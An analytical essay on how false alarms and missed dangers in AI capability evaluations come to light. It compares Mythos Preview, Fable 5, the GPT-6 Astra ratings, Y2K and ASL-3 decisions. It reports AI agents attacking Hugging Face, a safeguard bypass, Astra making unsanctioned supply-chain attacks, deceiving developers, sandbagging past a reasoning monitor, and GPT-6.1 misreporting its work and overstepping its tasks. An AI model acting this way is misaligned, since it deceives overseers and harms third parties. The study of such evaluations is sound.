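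The old score was a serious underestimate, and the ability was discovered late, but this was not a missed danger because nobody had declared a model safe for being bad at mathematics. The same fault could occur in a test of hazardous knowledge. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly gets no credit and appears to know less than it does. Evaluators might then clear it, and the low score would give them no reason to suspect the test.

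### The dates side by side

| Case | Assurance beforehand | Event | Discovery | Publication | Wrong verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Passed launch review | 24–25 April 2025 | By 27 April, from user feedback and internal signals | Full account on 2 May 2025 | Yes |
| Espionage with Claude Code | None that the attack contradicts | Under way by mid-September 2025 | Mid-September, by Anthropic's monitoring | 13 November 2025 | No |
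| Attack on Hugging Face | Staff let the evaluation continue (27 June); Sol rated below Critical (9 July) | 8–13 July 2026, with early signs from May | By Hugging Face in the week of 13 July; traced by OpenAI on 20 July | 16 and 21 July; technical reports on 26 August | Yes for 27 June; disputed for 9 July |
| Anthropic's test breaches | None about the models' abilities | From April 2026 | By late July, from a search of records | 30 July 2026 | No |
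| FrontierMath errors | Published scores that were too low | Before June 2026 | By June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Wrong score, but no verdict about safety |

Someone clearly gave a wrong assurance about a model's safety in only two of the five cases, and both times the developer itself revealed it. OpenAI disclosed its GPT-4o testers' doubts and the decision of 27 June. Hugging Face could announce that it had been attacked, but it could not have known what OpenAI's staff had concluded two weeks earlier. Victims and users can expose an event, but tracing it to a safety verdict usually requires access to the developer's records.

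### What stays unseen

The table includes only missed dangers that came to light, so we cannot use it to estimate what share of all missed dangers do. The cases do offer some clues about which kinds stay hidden.

A missed danger can stay hidden when nobody can trace the misuse to a model. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events during the intrusion and reconstructed the timeline within hours, but it could not identify the model until OpenAI found evidence in its own systems and came forward. If the attacker had been a criminal running an open-weight model, there might have been no company with records to check.

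Safeguards can even make an attack harder to trace. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety systems blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands and the systems could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. A victim without the equipment or skill to do that would have struggled more to find out what had happened.

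Models that stay inside a company are even less visible. The research model that led the attack was never meant for release, and OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. Outsiders know about its abilities only because it attacked an outsider. Axios reports that agents also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. If they had stopped there, no other company would have had anything to notice, and the public would have learned of the intrusion only if OpenAI had found it and chosen to publish it.

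Evaluators can also miss abilities that nobody has tried to bring out. Forlini reports that OpenAI gave some of the agents far more computing budget for reasoning than its public products allow. The agents then pooled what they learned. One of them worked out a way to get data from Hugging Face, and within hours hundreds of others were using it. An evaluator who carefully tested the same models, but with a single agent on an ordinary budget, might have seen nothing like this. In effect, the accident was an unplanned elicitation, and other combinations of models, tools and budgets remain untried.

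### Is the missed ability the silent error?

Matthew Childs argued in July 2026, with roughly 90% confidence, that when people measure what AI systems can do, they catch inflated scores and overlook missed abilities. This is almost the reverse of the view that missed dangers tend to surface while false alarms stay hidden.

He reasons that an inflated score draws attention. Reviewers ask for evidence, rivals have a motive to attack the score, and eventually someone runs the test again. If a test wrongly gives a system zero, there is no striking number to question, so researchers conclude that they tested for the ability and found nothing, and they move on.

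Childs gives two examples from his own research system. In the first, an ordinary audit found that the system's records overstated the difficulty of its achievements about 19-fold. In the second, he built a tool to measure whether what the system learned in one area helped it in another, and the tool showed essentially no benefit anywhere. He believed this result for about two weeks and began to change his research plans. Then he noticed that the score for a given target was exactly 1.64 whether the knowledge came from a related area, an unrelated one or scrambled data, so the tool could not have been measuring transfer. He rebuilt it and tested it on two air pollutants that follow the same physical law, where a working tool would have to detect transfer. The rebuilt tool found about 98% of the maximum possible benefit.

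Childs also cites work by others. In one case, a strict program for reading answers scored a model at zero, while a corrected program marked about three quarters of the same answers right. In another study, automatic checkers used in training rejected 10 to 16% of correct answers. The FrontierMath correction is his most prominent example.

The original version of Anthropic's espionage report gave the attackers' request rate as thousands per second. Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

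According to Childs, the attention an error gets is proportional to how often it occurs multiplied by how easy it is to detect. Suppose a team makes 10 mistakes of each kind in a year, and notices 8 of the inflated scores but only 1 of the missed abilities. It will spend most of its effort on preventing inflated scores. Even if missed abilities were five times as common, the team would notice only 5 of them and would still worry more about inflated scores.

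The evidence for the claim is suggestive but thin. Most of it comes from the research programme of one person, Childs, whose own measurements concern physical data such as air pollution, not language models. He acknowledges that a single vivid correction in mathematics may be influencing him too much, and that established benchmarks may already be better checked than he thinks. One of his results also counts against the idea that silent misses are everywhere. After improving his tool for one family of problems, he retested every candidate that the old version had rejected and recovered none, although he reclassified about a quarter from "no" to "unknown". He has done this only once, so it is weak evidence too.

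His claim is compatible with the earlier argument about release decisions, because in both cases the errors that surface are in results people have reason to check. In research, people build on a high score, cite it and try to reproduce it, so they have many chances to discover that it was too high, while a score of zero ends the inquiry. In a release decision, a finding of danger can end the inquiry.

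Whether an error is caught also depends on access to the model. According to Childs, inflated scores get caught because someone reruns the test. Outsiders can do that to check an exaggerated claim about a public chatbot's skill at mathematics, but not one about a withheld model's hacking skill.

How visible a missed dangerous ability is depends partly on timing. Before release, a model's failure on a hacking test is the kind of result that Childs worries about. Sol failed to produce a complete browser attack, OpenAI recorded the failure, and nothing about the failure itself gave a reason to check it. Misuse or an accident may later contradict such a result, but until then a missed danger is as hard to notice as any other missed ability.

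An underestimate of a model's hacking ability may attract even less attention than an underestimate of its mathematical ability. A company whose model scores too low in mathematics has a commercial reason to complain about the test. If the model scores too low on a test of hacking ability, the company can release it with fewer restrictions, so it has much less reason to question the test.

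## Can a false alarm about a withheld model be exposed?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several coherent paragraphs, but did not release the full version. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It published a much smaller version, called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, ending in November 2019 with the full model, which was about twelve times the size of the one published in February.

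OpenAI said at the time that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That is weak evidence of a false alarm, because the statement covered nine months in which the public had only the smaller versions and, from August, a copy of about the full size built by two recent graduates. OpenAI's research partners had meanwhile found that readers thought the model's text convincing and that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda. So the company was right about what GPT-2 could do, though it seems to have been wrong about how soon people would abuse it.

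After November anyone could have tried to settle whether GPT-2 was dangerous, but few people had a reason to publish a finding that it was harmless. OpenAI introduced the much stronger GPT-3 in 2020, and people moved on from the argument over GPT-2.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a more specific claim in April 2026, which gave outsiders more to test. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies use the model to secure important software. Anthropic described the model as a leap in both vulnerability discovery and exploit development, two skills that Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates. An attack needs both. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software, and exploit development means working out how to use a known weakness, for example by finding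 the exact input that makes a program run the attacker's code.

AISI tested the model and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Some of the tests were "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

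AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. The model also did not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which was built around industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary computing part, so AISI learned little about its skill with industrial equipment.

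### The sceptics' case

Within about three weeks, sceptics could point to a rival model. AISI published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April, according to Digital Today. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5 a 71.4% success rate on expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, which is slightly below Mythos Preview's score in AISI's first report. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public and no cyber catastrophe had followed, so some people concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated.

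The lack of a catastrophe was the weaker of the argument's two parts, because only a few weeks had passed and OpenAI had been adding safeguards against cyber misuse to its models since February. The similar scores were a better reason for doubt. If a publicly available model could do what Mythos Preview could, either Anthropic's warning was overblown or the public was already exposed to the same danger.

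Epoch found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were less similar than they had seemed. Some of the published comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, taken partway through development, which was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks. The version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. AISI later tested the April version, which finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The sceptics had also relied on tests that both models nearly aced. Two models with near-perfect scores may still differ a lot in ability, and it takes a harder test to find out.

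### Exploit development: seven months ahead

By June harder exams were available. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into one index and fitted a trend line to the scores of leading models since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, so the gap between the two models is uncertain, but Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploit development.

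Outsiders still had to take some of this on trust. Much of the jump came from four sets of tests, one of which Anthropic built and ran itself. For another, ExploitBench, Epoch had the full record of every attempt by the other models but only the published averages for the April version. A third, AISI's network simulations, provides the strongest support because AISI had no stake in selling the model.

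The 7 months are also a rough estimate of how long the model's lead could last. If other developers had kept to the trend, they would have matched Mythos Preview by about November 2026.

### Finding flaws: the spending problem

Epoch was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. The best models had nearly mastered every benchmark it knew of for that skill, so it looked at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 organisations using the model had recorded. The number rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May.

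That evidence looks strong, but it doesn't separate a better model from a harder search. Some partners' reports agreed with it. Mozilla judged the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model had not found any new kind of flaw. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for Glasswing, so the partners were suddenly searching much harder. A rise of 262% means about 3.6 times as many recorded flaws. Companies would have produced the same graph if they had spent 3.6 times as much on an older model and found flaws in proportion. Testing this would require giving an older model the same budget and code. The partners had little reason to do that, since they wanted to fix their software, not measure the model.

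According to Epoch, a startup called AISLE claims that even some small models with openly available weights could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it if someone has already picked out the suspicious code. Still, if small models are good enough at recognition, defenders could run many of them in parallel over a large program, and much of Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery would disappear.

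The most useful comparison came from curl, a widely used library for transferring data. Its maintainers had already run several AI scanners over the code, which provided something close to the missing baseline. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and reported four that did not exist. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. However, curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and a program with few flaws left can't show much difference between a good scanner and an excellent one.

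Epoch concluded overall that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too. Its advantage was probably in judging which flaws mattered and raising fewer false positives. Curl's maintainers also said it raised few false positives, despite the four wrong reports. These advantages could matter a good deal in practice, because people have to check every report, but they are smaller than the leap Anthropic announced.

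The claim about exploits held up, but the claim about discovery was still doubtful two months later, so a single verdict of true or false on "the Mythos warning" would be misleading. No benchmark can test a third claim, that the model was too dangerous to release, because the danger depends on how many attackers would use the model and how quickly defenders could patch their systems. The next section considers whether the patching prevented any attacks.

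### Claude Fable 5: an alarm tested within weeks

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two more models built on the same underlying system. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Fable 5 had strong safeguards, including classifiers that blocked many cyber requests, and went on general sale. Three days later the US government put both under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

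Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by prompting it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the report and issued the order. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. It reported that many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that all of them, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

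If that is right, the bypass gave the public nothing it did not already have, and the order rested on a false alarm about the public version of the model. But Anthropic had a stake in the result because it was losing customers' business, and it chose and ran the comparison. Its post summarises Amazon's report in a few sentences and leaves out the prompts and the list of flaws, so a reader can't repeat the test even though most of the weaker models are easy to obtain.

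Most of what is public about the other parties' views comes from Anthropic. Anthropic says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon, but does not say whether Amazon agreed that the finding was minor. It also says that researchers at CAISI, as the American testing centre was then called, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI published that assessment, it would show that the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that the Commerce Department had just judged inadequate. Anthropic does not quote the Department's reasons for imposing or lifting the order.

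The Department's actions also do not show whether the alarm was false. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Officials would have lifted them whether they thought the alarm had been false or thought it had been justified and Anthropic had fixed the problem.

Anthropic's comparison covered only one technique, so it did not show that Fable 5 was safe in general. Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, a prompt that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, but it expected people to find lesser jailbreaks. And if eight models can all write the same exploit, all eight may be dangerous, although banning only one would then make little sense.

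Even with these doubts, the government's alarm was tested much more quickly than the one about Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was already on sale, so customers went without a tool and Anthropic lost money every day of the suspension. Anthropic, accused of selling a dangerous product, had the staff, access and motive to look for a mistake. The accusation concerned particular flaws in particular programs, and suitable comparison models were already public, so Anthropic could give another model the same task and compare the results.

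This pressure to correct a false alarm doesn't exist when a developer raises the alarm about its own unreleased model. The company with full access issued the warning, and customers don't miss the model because they have never used it. To show that Mythos Preview was less remarkable than claimed, Anthropic would have had to contradict its own statements.

The episode inconvenienced programmers even if the alarm was false. Anthropic acknowledged that its new classifier blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Programmers would have noticed the refusals, but most would not have known that a disputed report from Amazon had caused them.

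### The "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra shows how far outsiders can check a company's rating of a model that is on sale but has some abilities blocked. In August 2026 OpenAI said that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyber capability. On 1 September it replaced this precautionary classification, announcing in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold and was the first to do so.

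Commentators also disagreed about the threshold after the Hugging Face attack. It requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" or new kinds of attack on hardened targets. "Hardened" means that the owners have added strong protections. Most of the argument about the rating is over the words "hardened" and "many".

OpenAI's evidence includes Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. But OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the score may be inflated because the model had probably seen some old flaws during training. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then remembered a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August, after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better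 than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI later put Astra's success rate on flaws from those months at 31.5% of attempts. The two percentages are based on different scoring rules, so the drop from 100% overstates the effect of memory.

The strongest evidence came when human experts directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both. It chained the browser flaws into an attack that broke out of the browser's protective isolation and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

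OpenAI also gave the model to Irregular, a security company, whose results are harder to reconcile with the rating. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real, current software and devices, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found unknown flaws in real products, including a serious one in a widely used database. But it solved none of the hardest group of challenges, and Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets."

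Both accounts can be accurate. Irregular may have meant stronger protection than OpenAI did, and its experts may have drawn less out of the model than OpenAI's own staff could. But the threshold requires success against many hardened systems, and OpenAI has described success against one browser and one operating system. The published evidence is stronger support for calling the model dangerous than for calling it Critical. OpenAI responds that tests give a lower bound and that better prompting or longer runs could bring out more. That is a good reason for caution, but it also means that no list of failures could show the rating to be too high. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, got the same rating in November, and Infobae reports that the 15 hardest challenges in Irregular's evaluation again went unsolved.

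AISI's work helps only in part. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes AISI's September finding that Astra had completed unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker slips malicious code into software the victim relies on. Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive developers, and sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and then did it anyway. AISI ran the test with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off and noted that the model may have realised it was in a simulation. The test measured whether Astra would exceed its instructions. That matters a great deal for safety, but a model could exceed its instructions and still be unable to break into a hardened system. AISI's later Zero Energy test, which Astra passed in every completed run,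 comes closer to measuring the threshold, despite the gaps in the network's defences.

Ordinary users can add little evidence of a false alarm, because OpenAI first opened the advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company expected its safeguards to flag some legitimate work by mistake, including work unrelated to security. Such flags show errors in the safeguards, not in the rating.

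OpenAI's biology and chemistry rating of the same model, Astra, shows how a cautious method can produce a warning. OpenAI treats Astra as High, the level at which a model could help a novice create a known severe threat, because it reached the company's pass marks on three of four tests. One of those tests had 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge and a pass mark of 80%. Astra scored 63.3% and passed only because OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. OpenAI does this because a model that refuses may well know the answer. But training a model to refuse more questions can raise its adjusted score without any change in what it knows. OpenAI calls the classification precautionary and says that laboratory studies with people may change it.

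### Models that outsiders cannot try

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour in Astra than in its predecessor. The model sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on those points.

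This verdict concerned how the model tended to behave rather than a dangerous capability, but outsiders cannot check it either. OpenAI did not publish a system card. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company planned to look for the cause of the problem and reuse the underlying base model in later versions.

The later version provides only ambiguous evidence about whether withholding GPT-6.1 was a false alarm. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after scrapping its predecessor. According to a summary of its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model was level with GPT-6 Astra on most tests of behaviour but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.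 OpenAI therefore released a model with at least a milder form of one of the faults for which it had held back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse, or OpenAI may have been too strict in September or too lenient in November. Scores for GPT-6.1 on the same tests would help considerably in deciding between these explanations.

Warnings about unreleased models became broader that autumn. Mills (2026) reported on 24 November, in *AI employees sound alarm*, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that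 could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

The number of sources is strong evidence that the worry is real and widespread, but weaker evidence that the models are uncontrollable. Alarmed people have more reason to speak to a reporter, and employees who saw the same internal results would not be independent witnesses. Mills's sources disagreed about whether the problem could be solved, and an outsider cannot tell who is right.

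Outsiders can check some achievements of withheld models. Mills mentions that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in number theory, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. Similarly, when a developer publishes a security flaw after its owner has fixed it, security researchers can confirm that the flaw was real and serious, though not how much human help the model had or how many times it failed first. Outsiders have no comparable object to inspect when a developer claims that a model is hard to control. The closest equivalent is a record of what the model did, such as the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, and the developer decides who may read it.

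### Four ways an alarm gets tested

**Partners** can try a restricted model on real systems. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said leading models including Mythos Preview did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, and Amazon's cloud business said the model helped it strengthen code it had already tested heavily. But developers choose their partners and often pay for the usage, and the partners are defenders who own the code. They therefore learn how well a model finds flaws when the owner cooperates, but not how far a criminal would get without that help. Without a comparison like curl's, they also cannot tell how much of the result an older model would have achieved.

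**Official testers** such as AISI are the best check on an exaggerated claim because they can switch off the safeguards and run the same tests on several companies' models. However, they depend on what the developer provides. Some of AISI's results on Astra appeared in OpenAI's system card, with the caveat that limited time had reduced the depth of the analysis. Testers also find it easier to confirm an alarm than to show that it was false. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge and hide it, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught Astra less than 11% of the time, whereas it caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. OpenAI has not reported that Astra does this unprompted, but a tester who sees a future model fail will have more trouble knowing whether the failure is genuine.

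Rivals catching up is the one way of exposing a false alarm that the developer cannot block. Once another company releases an equally strong model, people can see what happens when the public has it. GPT-5.5 seemed to provide this test within weeks, but some of the comparisons used the weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests too easy to show a difference between the two models. Two models with matching scores on a few benchmarks may not be equally dangerous, and the rival may add safeguards of its own. If every company restricts its strongest models, the public never gets an unrestricted one to judge by.

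**Later release** gives the fullest test when the developer releases the same model it warned about, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. That has become less likely. Fable 5 gave ordinary users access to the system behind Mythos 5, but its safeguards blocked the disputed abilities, so a summer without incidents on Fable 5 would be almost no evidence about whether Mythos 5 was dangerous. By the time a developer feels able to remove such safeguards, defenders may have fixed the flaws the model could have exploited. A harmless release would then be equally consistent with a false alarm and with a correct warning that people acted on in time.

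## If a warning is heeded and no harm follows, was it wrong?

When people act effectively on a correct warning, no harm follows, and the effort looks like a waste. People call this the preparedness paradox. No harm follows a false alarm either, so the better the precautions work, the less the outcome shows about whether the warning was correct.

Suppose a warning has an even chance of being right, and a real danger would cause harm 90% of the time without precautions. If nobody takes precautions and a year passes without harm, the chance that the danger was real falls from 50% to about 9%. If people take precautions that cut the chance of harm from a real danger to 5%, a year without harm lowers the chance that the danger was real only to about 49%. To learn more, people need to know what happened to somebody who faced the same danger without the precautions.

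### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved storage by writing years with two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s many people feared that systems everywhere would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) puts the estimated cost of checking and replacing them at $A12 billion in Australia and as much as US$500 billion worldwide. Very little happened when the date changed. *IYCC Conference Call (5)* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2000) records that 142 countries had sent status reports to the international coordinators by 4 January. The coordinators mentioned two outages on that day's call, one of which was a failed temperature gauge at an aluminium facility in Venezuela.

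Officials took the lack of major failures as proof that the repairs had worked. John Koskinen, the White House coordinator, said so to the US government's Office of International Information Programs that month. Bruce McConnell, who ran a coordination centre set up under the United Nations, said in February that the work had averted a crisis (USINFO, 2000). Quiggin, an Australian economist who had doubted the warnings in print in 1999, concluded from the same outcome that most of the money had been wasted.

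His main evidence is a comparison between countries. Italy's official year 2000 body first met in February 1999, and Italian repairs covered only critical systems. Eastern Europe and poorer countries did almost nothing. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw most of their embassy staff from some of the unprepared countries, and a British body advised travellers to stay away from Italy and Germany for five weeks. None of these places had serious trouble, and neither did the small businesses and schools in richer countries that had skipped the repairs.

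Koskinen answered that the less prepared countries relied less on computers and had learned from other countries' repairs. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) also argued that Russia and eastern Europe depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. Quiggin replied that this might be true of very poor countries but not of Italy, where computers were everywhere. If anything, he thought, countries with older machines should have suffered more, because the two-digit dates were in the old code. He also doubted that Italy had borrowed other countries' solutions, because by the official account engineers had to check vast numbers of individual devices, which they could hardly do on another country's behalf. And if borrowing did work, Australia could have done it too.

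The countries' Y2K efforts may have differed less than they seemed to. The widely quoted £1.6 million for Italian government spending covered only the coordinating body's running costs, according to Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*. A press report reproduced by the Cult Education Institute, *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, says that outsiders had often judged foreign readiness from scarce or vague data, and that many countries may have worked harder in the last months than anyone realised.

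Even if Quiggin's figures are right, Italy still repaired its critical systems and left much of the rest. That is close to the policy Quiggin recommends, which is to repair what must never stop and fix everything else when it breaks. The comparison is fairly good evidence that this cheaper policy would have served Australia and the United States nearly as well. It is much weaker evidence about what would have happened if nobody had made repairs, because Italy could not then have bought repaired software or learned from other countries' repairs.

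Quiggin also argues that the answer was available before the deadline. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and the consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would come that year. About twice as many should have followed in 2000. But nobody reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, so on that reasoning none should have been expected in 2000 either. However, many of these organisations had already made repairs, which may be why they had no failures, and the same doubt applies to January 2000. The poorly prepared organisations are the useful cases, but Quiggin mentions only that there were some, not how many.

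The answer also depends on which warning people mean. The year 2000 fault was real, and surveys before the date change found that over 70% of companies had already had glitches from it. The public didn't know about nearly all of these because the companies had fixed them quickly. The prediction that such glitches would spread into an economic disaster looks much more like a false alarm, but governments did little to find out whether it was. Australia's 17-page report on its programme, for example, did not compare costs and benefits.

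### Six weeks of quiet after Mythos

Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) appeared on 20 May, six weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and released it only to selected partners. Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, called the model a real technical advance but thought the reaction went beyond what anyone knew about its effect on actual hacking. Others said attackers were already doing well without AI. Cynthia Kaiser, formerly of the FBI, noted that some ransomware attacks take less than an hour and that most threats do not involve AI.

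These are arguments about how hackers work, and they deserve more weight than the bare fact that no wave of attacks had followed. At least five explanations fit that fact:

| Why there was no wave of attacks | What it would mean for the warning | What people knew by 20 May |
|---|---|---|
| The model adds little to what attackers can already do | It was exaggerated | One researcher with early access said AI had for months, if not years, found more bugs than people could handle |
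| Attackers could not get the model | Nobody has tested it | Only selected organisations had access |
| Defenders fixed the flaws first | It may have been correct and useful | Banks were repairing scores of weaknesses |
| Too little time had passed | It is too early to judge | Six weeks had passed |
| Attacks took place, but nobody noticed them or linked them to AI | It may have been correct | Google had just reported a crime group using AI to find an unknown flaw for mass attacks |

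Restricted access alone is enough to explain the six weeks without a disaster. Anthropic had warned that the fallout from the model's spread could be severe, and the model had not spread. Those six weeks are therefore almost no evidence of what would happen if criminals had it. In the year 2000 case, some countries, such as Italy, had gone without the main precaution, so their results could be compared with those of countries that took it. Anthropic's restriction protected everybody, including companies that had done nothing to prepare, which left no unprotected group for comparison.

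Patching probably explains less. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay published that April, Schneier and David Lie wrote that roughly 50 organisations had access, mostly makers of very widely used software. Those companies could patch first, but makers of medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking software were largely left out. If attackers had been able to use the model, they would have had plenty of unpatched targets.

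On 17 April, a reader commenting under Schneier's essay saw no flood of patches for critical flaws and concluded that there was no evidence for the model's abilities. But companies need time to confirm a flaw, repair it and publish it, so the lack of patches by then was weak evidence against those abilities. Epoch AI's count, described in the previous section, later showed a sharp rise in the serious flaws that organisations using the model recorded in April and May.

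The Google case is harder to interpret. It shows that criminals were using AI to find new flaws, which is evidence against the view that the danger was imaginary. But Insurance Journal does not connect the case with Mythos Preview, and the group may have used a much weaker model. If so, the case supports the view that the dangerous ability was already available. In May it was reasonable to conclude that fears of immediate chaos had been too strong, but direct testing was still needed to determine whether Mythos Preview was dangerous.

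### "We cannot rule it out"

Anthropic and OpenAI had by then each given a more guarded kind of warning. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for the first time. These included classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and stronger defences against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required the protections for any model that reached the threshold, and for any model that the company could not show was far enough below it. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said the worry was that a model could help a novice terrorist make a much more destructive weapon.

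Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one of the tests behind the decision, a small trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to *Claude 4*, a technical primer on the models, the group without Claude scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. This was below the threshold of 2.8 that Anthropic had set, but the company thought the result was too close to rule out the danger.

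The trial was too small to show whether the uplift was above or below the line of 2.8 times. The primer gives each average a margin of 13 percentage points, so the scores could have been as close as 38% and 50%, an uplift of 1.3 times, or as far apart as 12% and 76%, an uplift of over 6 times. Since 2.8 is well inside that range, "we cannot rule it out" was a fair description of what Anthropic knew.

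OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out long tasks. It treated the model as having reached the "High" level in biology and chemistry, but acknowledged in the system card, *ChatGPT Agent*, that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that earlier models had been close to that level, and that a series of small improvements could take a model past it without any one of them looking important.

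The test results were mixed. On virology troubleshooting, ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier models. It answered 4 of ten very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature, while OpenAI's older o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought it could considerably help graduate students with laboratory experience. They also thought that inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and that some of its mistakes could set people back by months.

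OpenAI also gave quizzes to contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology. Each person took one quiz with ordinary web resources and one with those resources plus ChatGPT agent. On questions about the toxin abrin, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On anthrax questions, it was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it. OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect.

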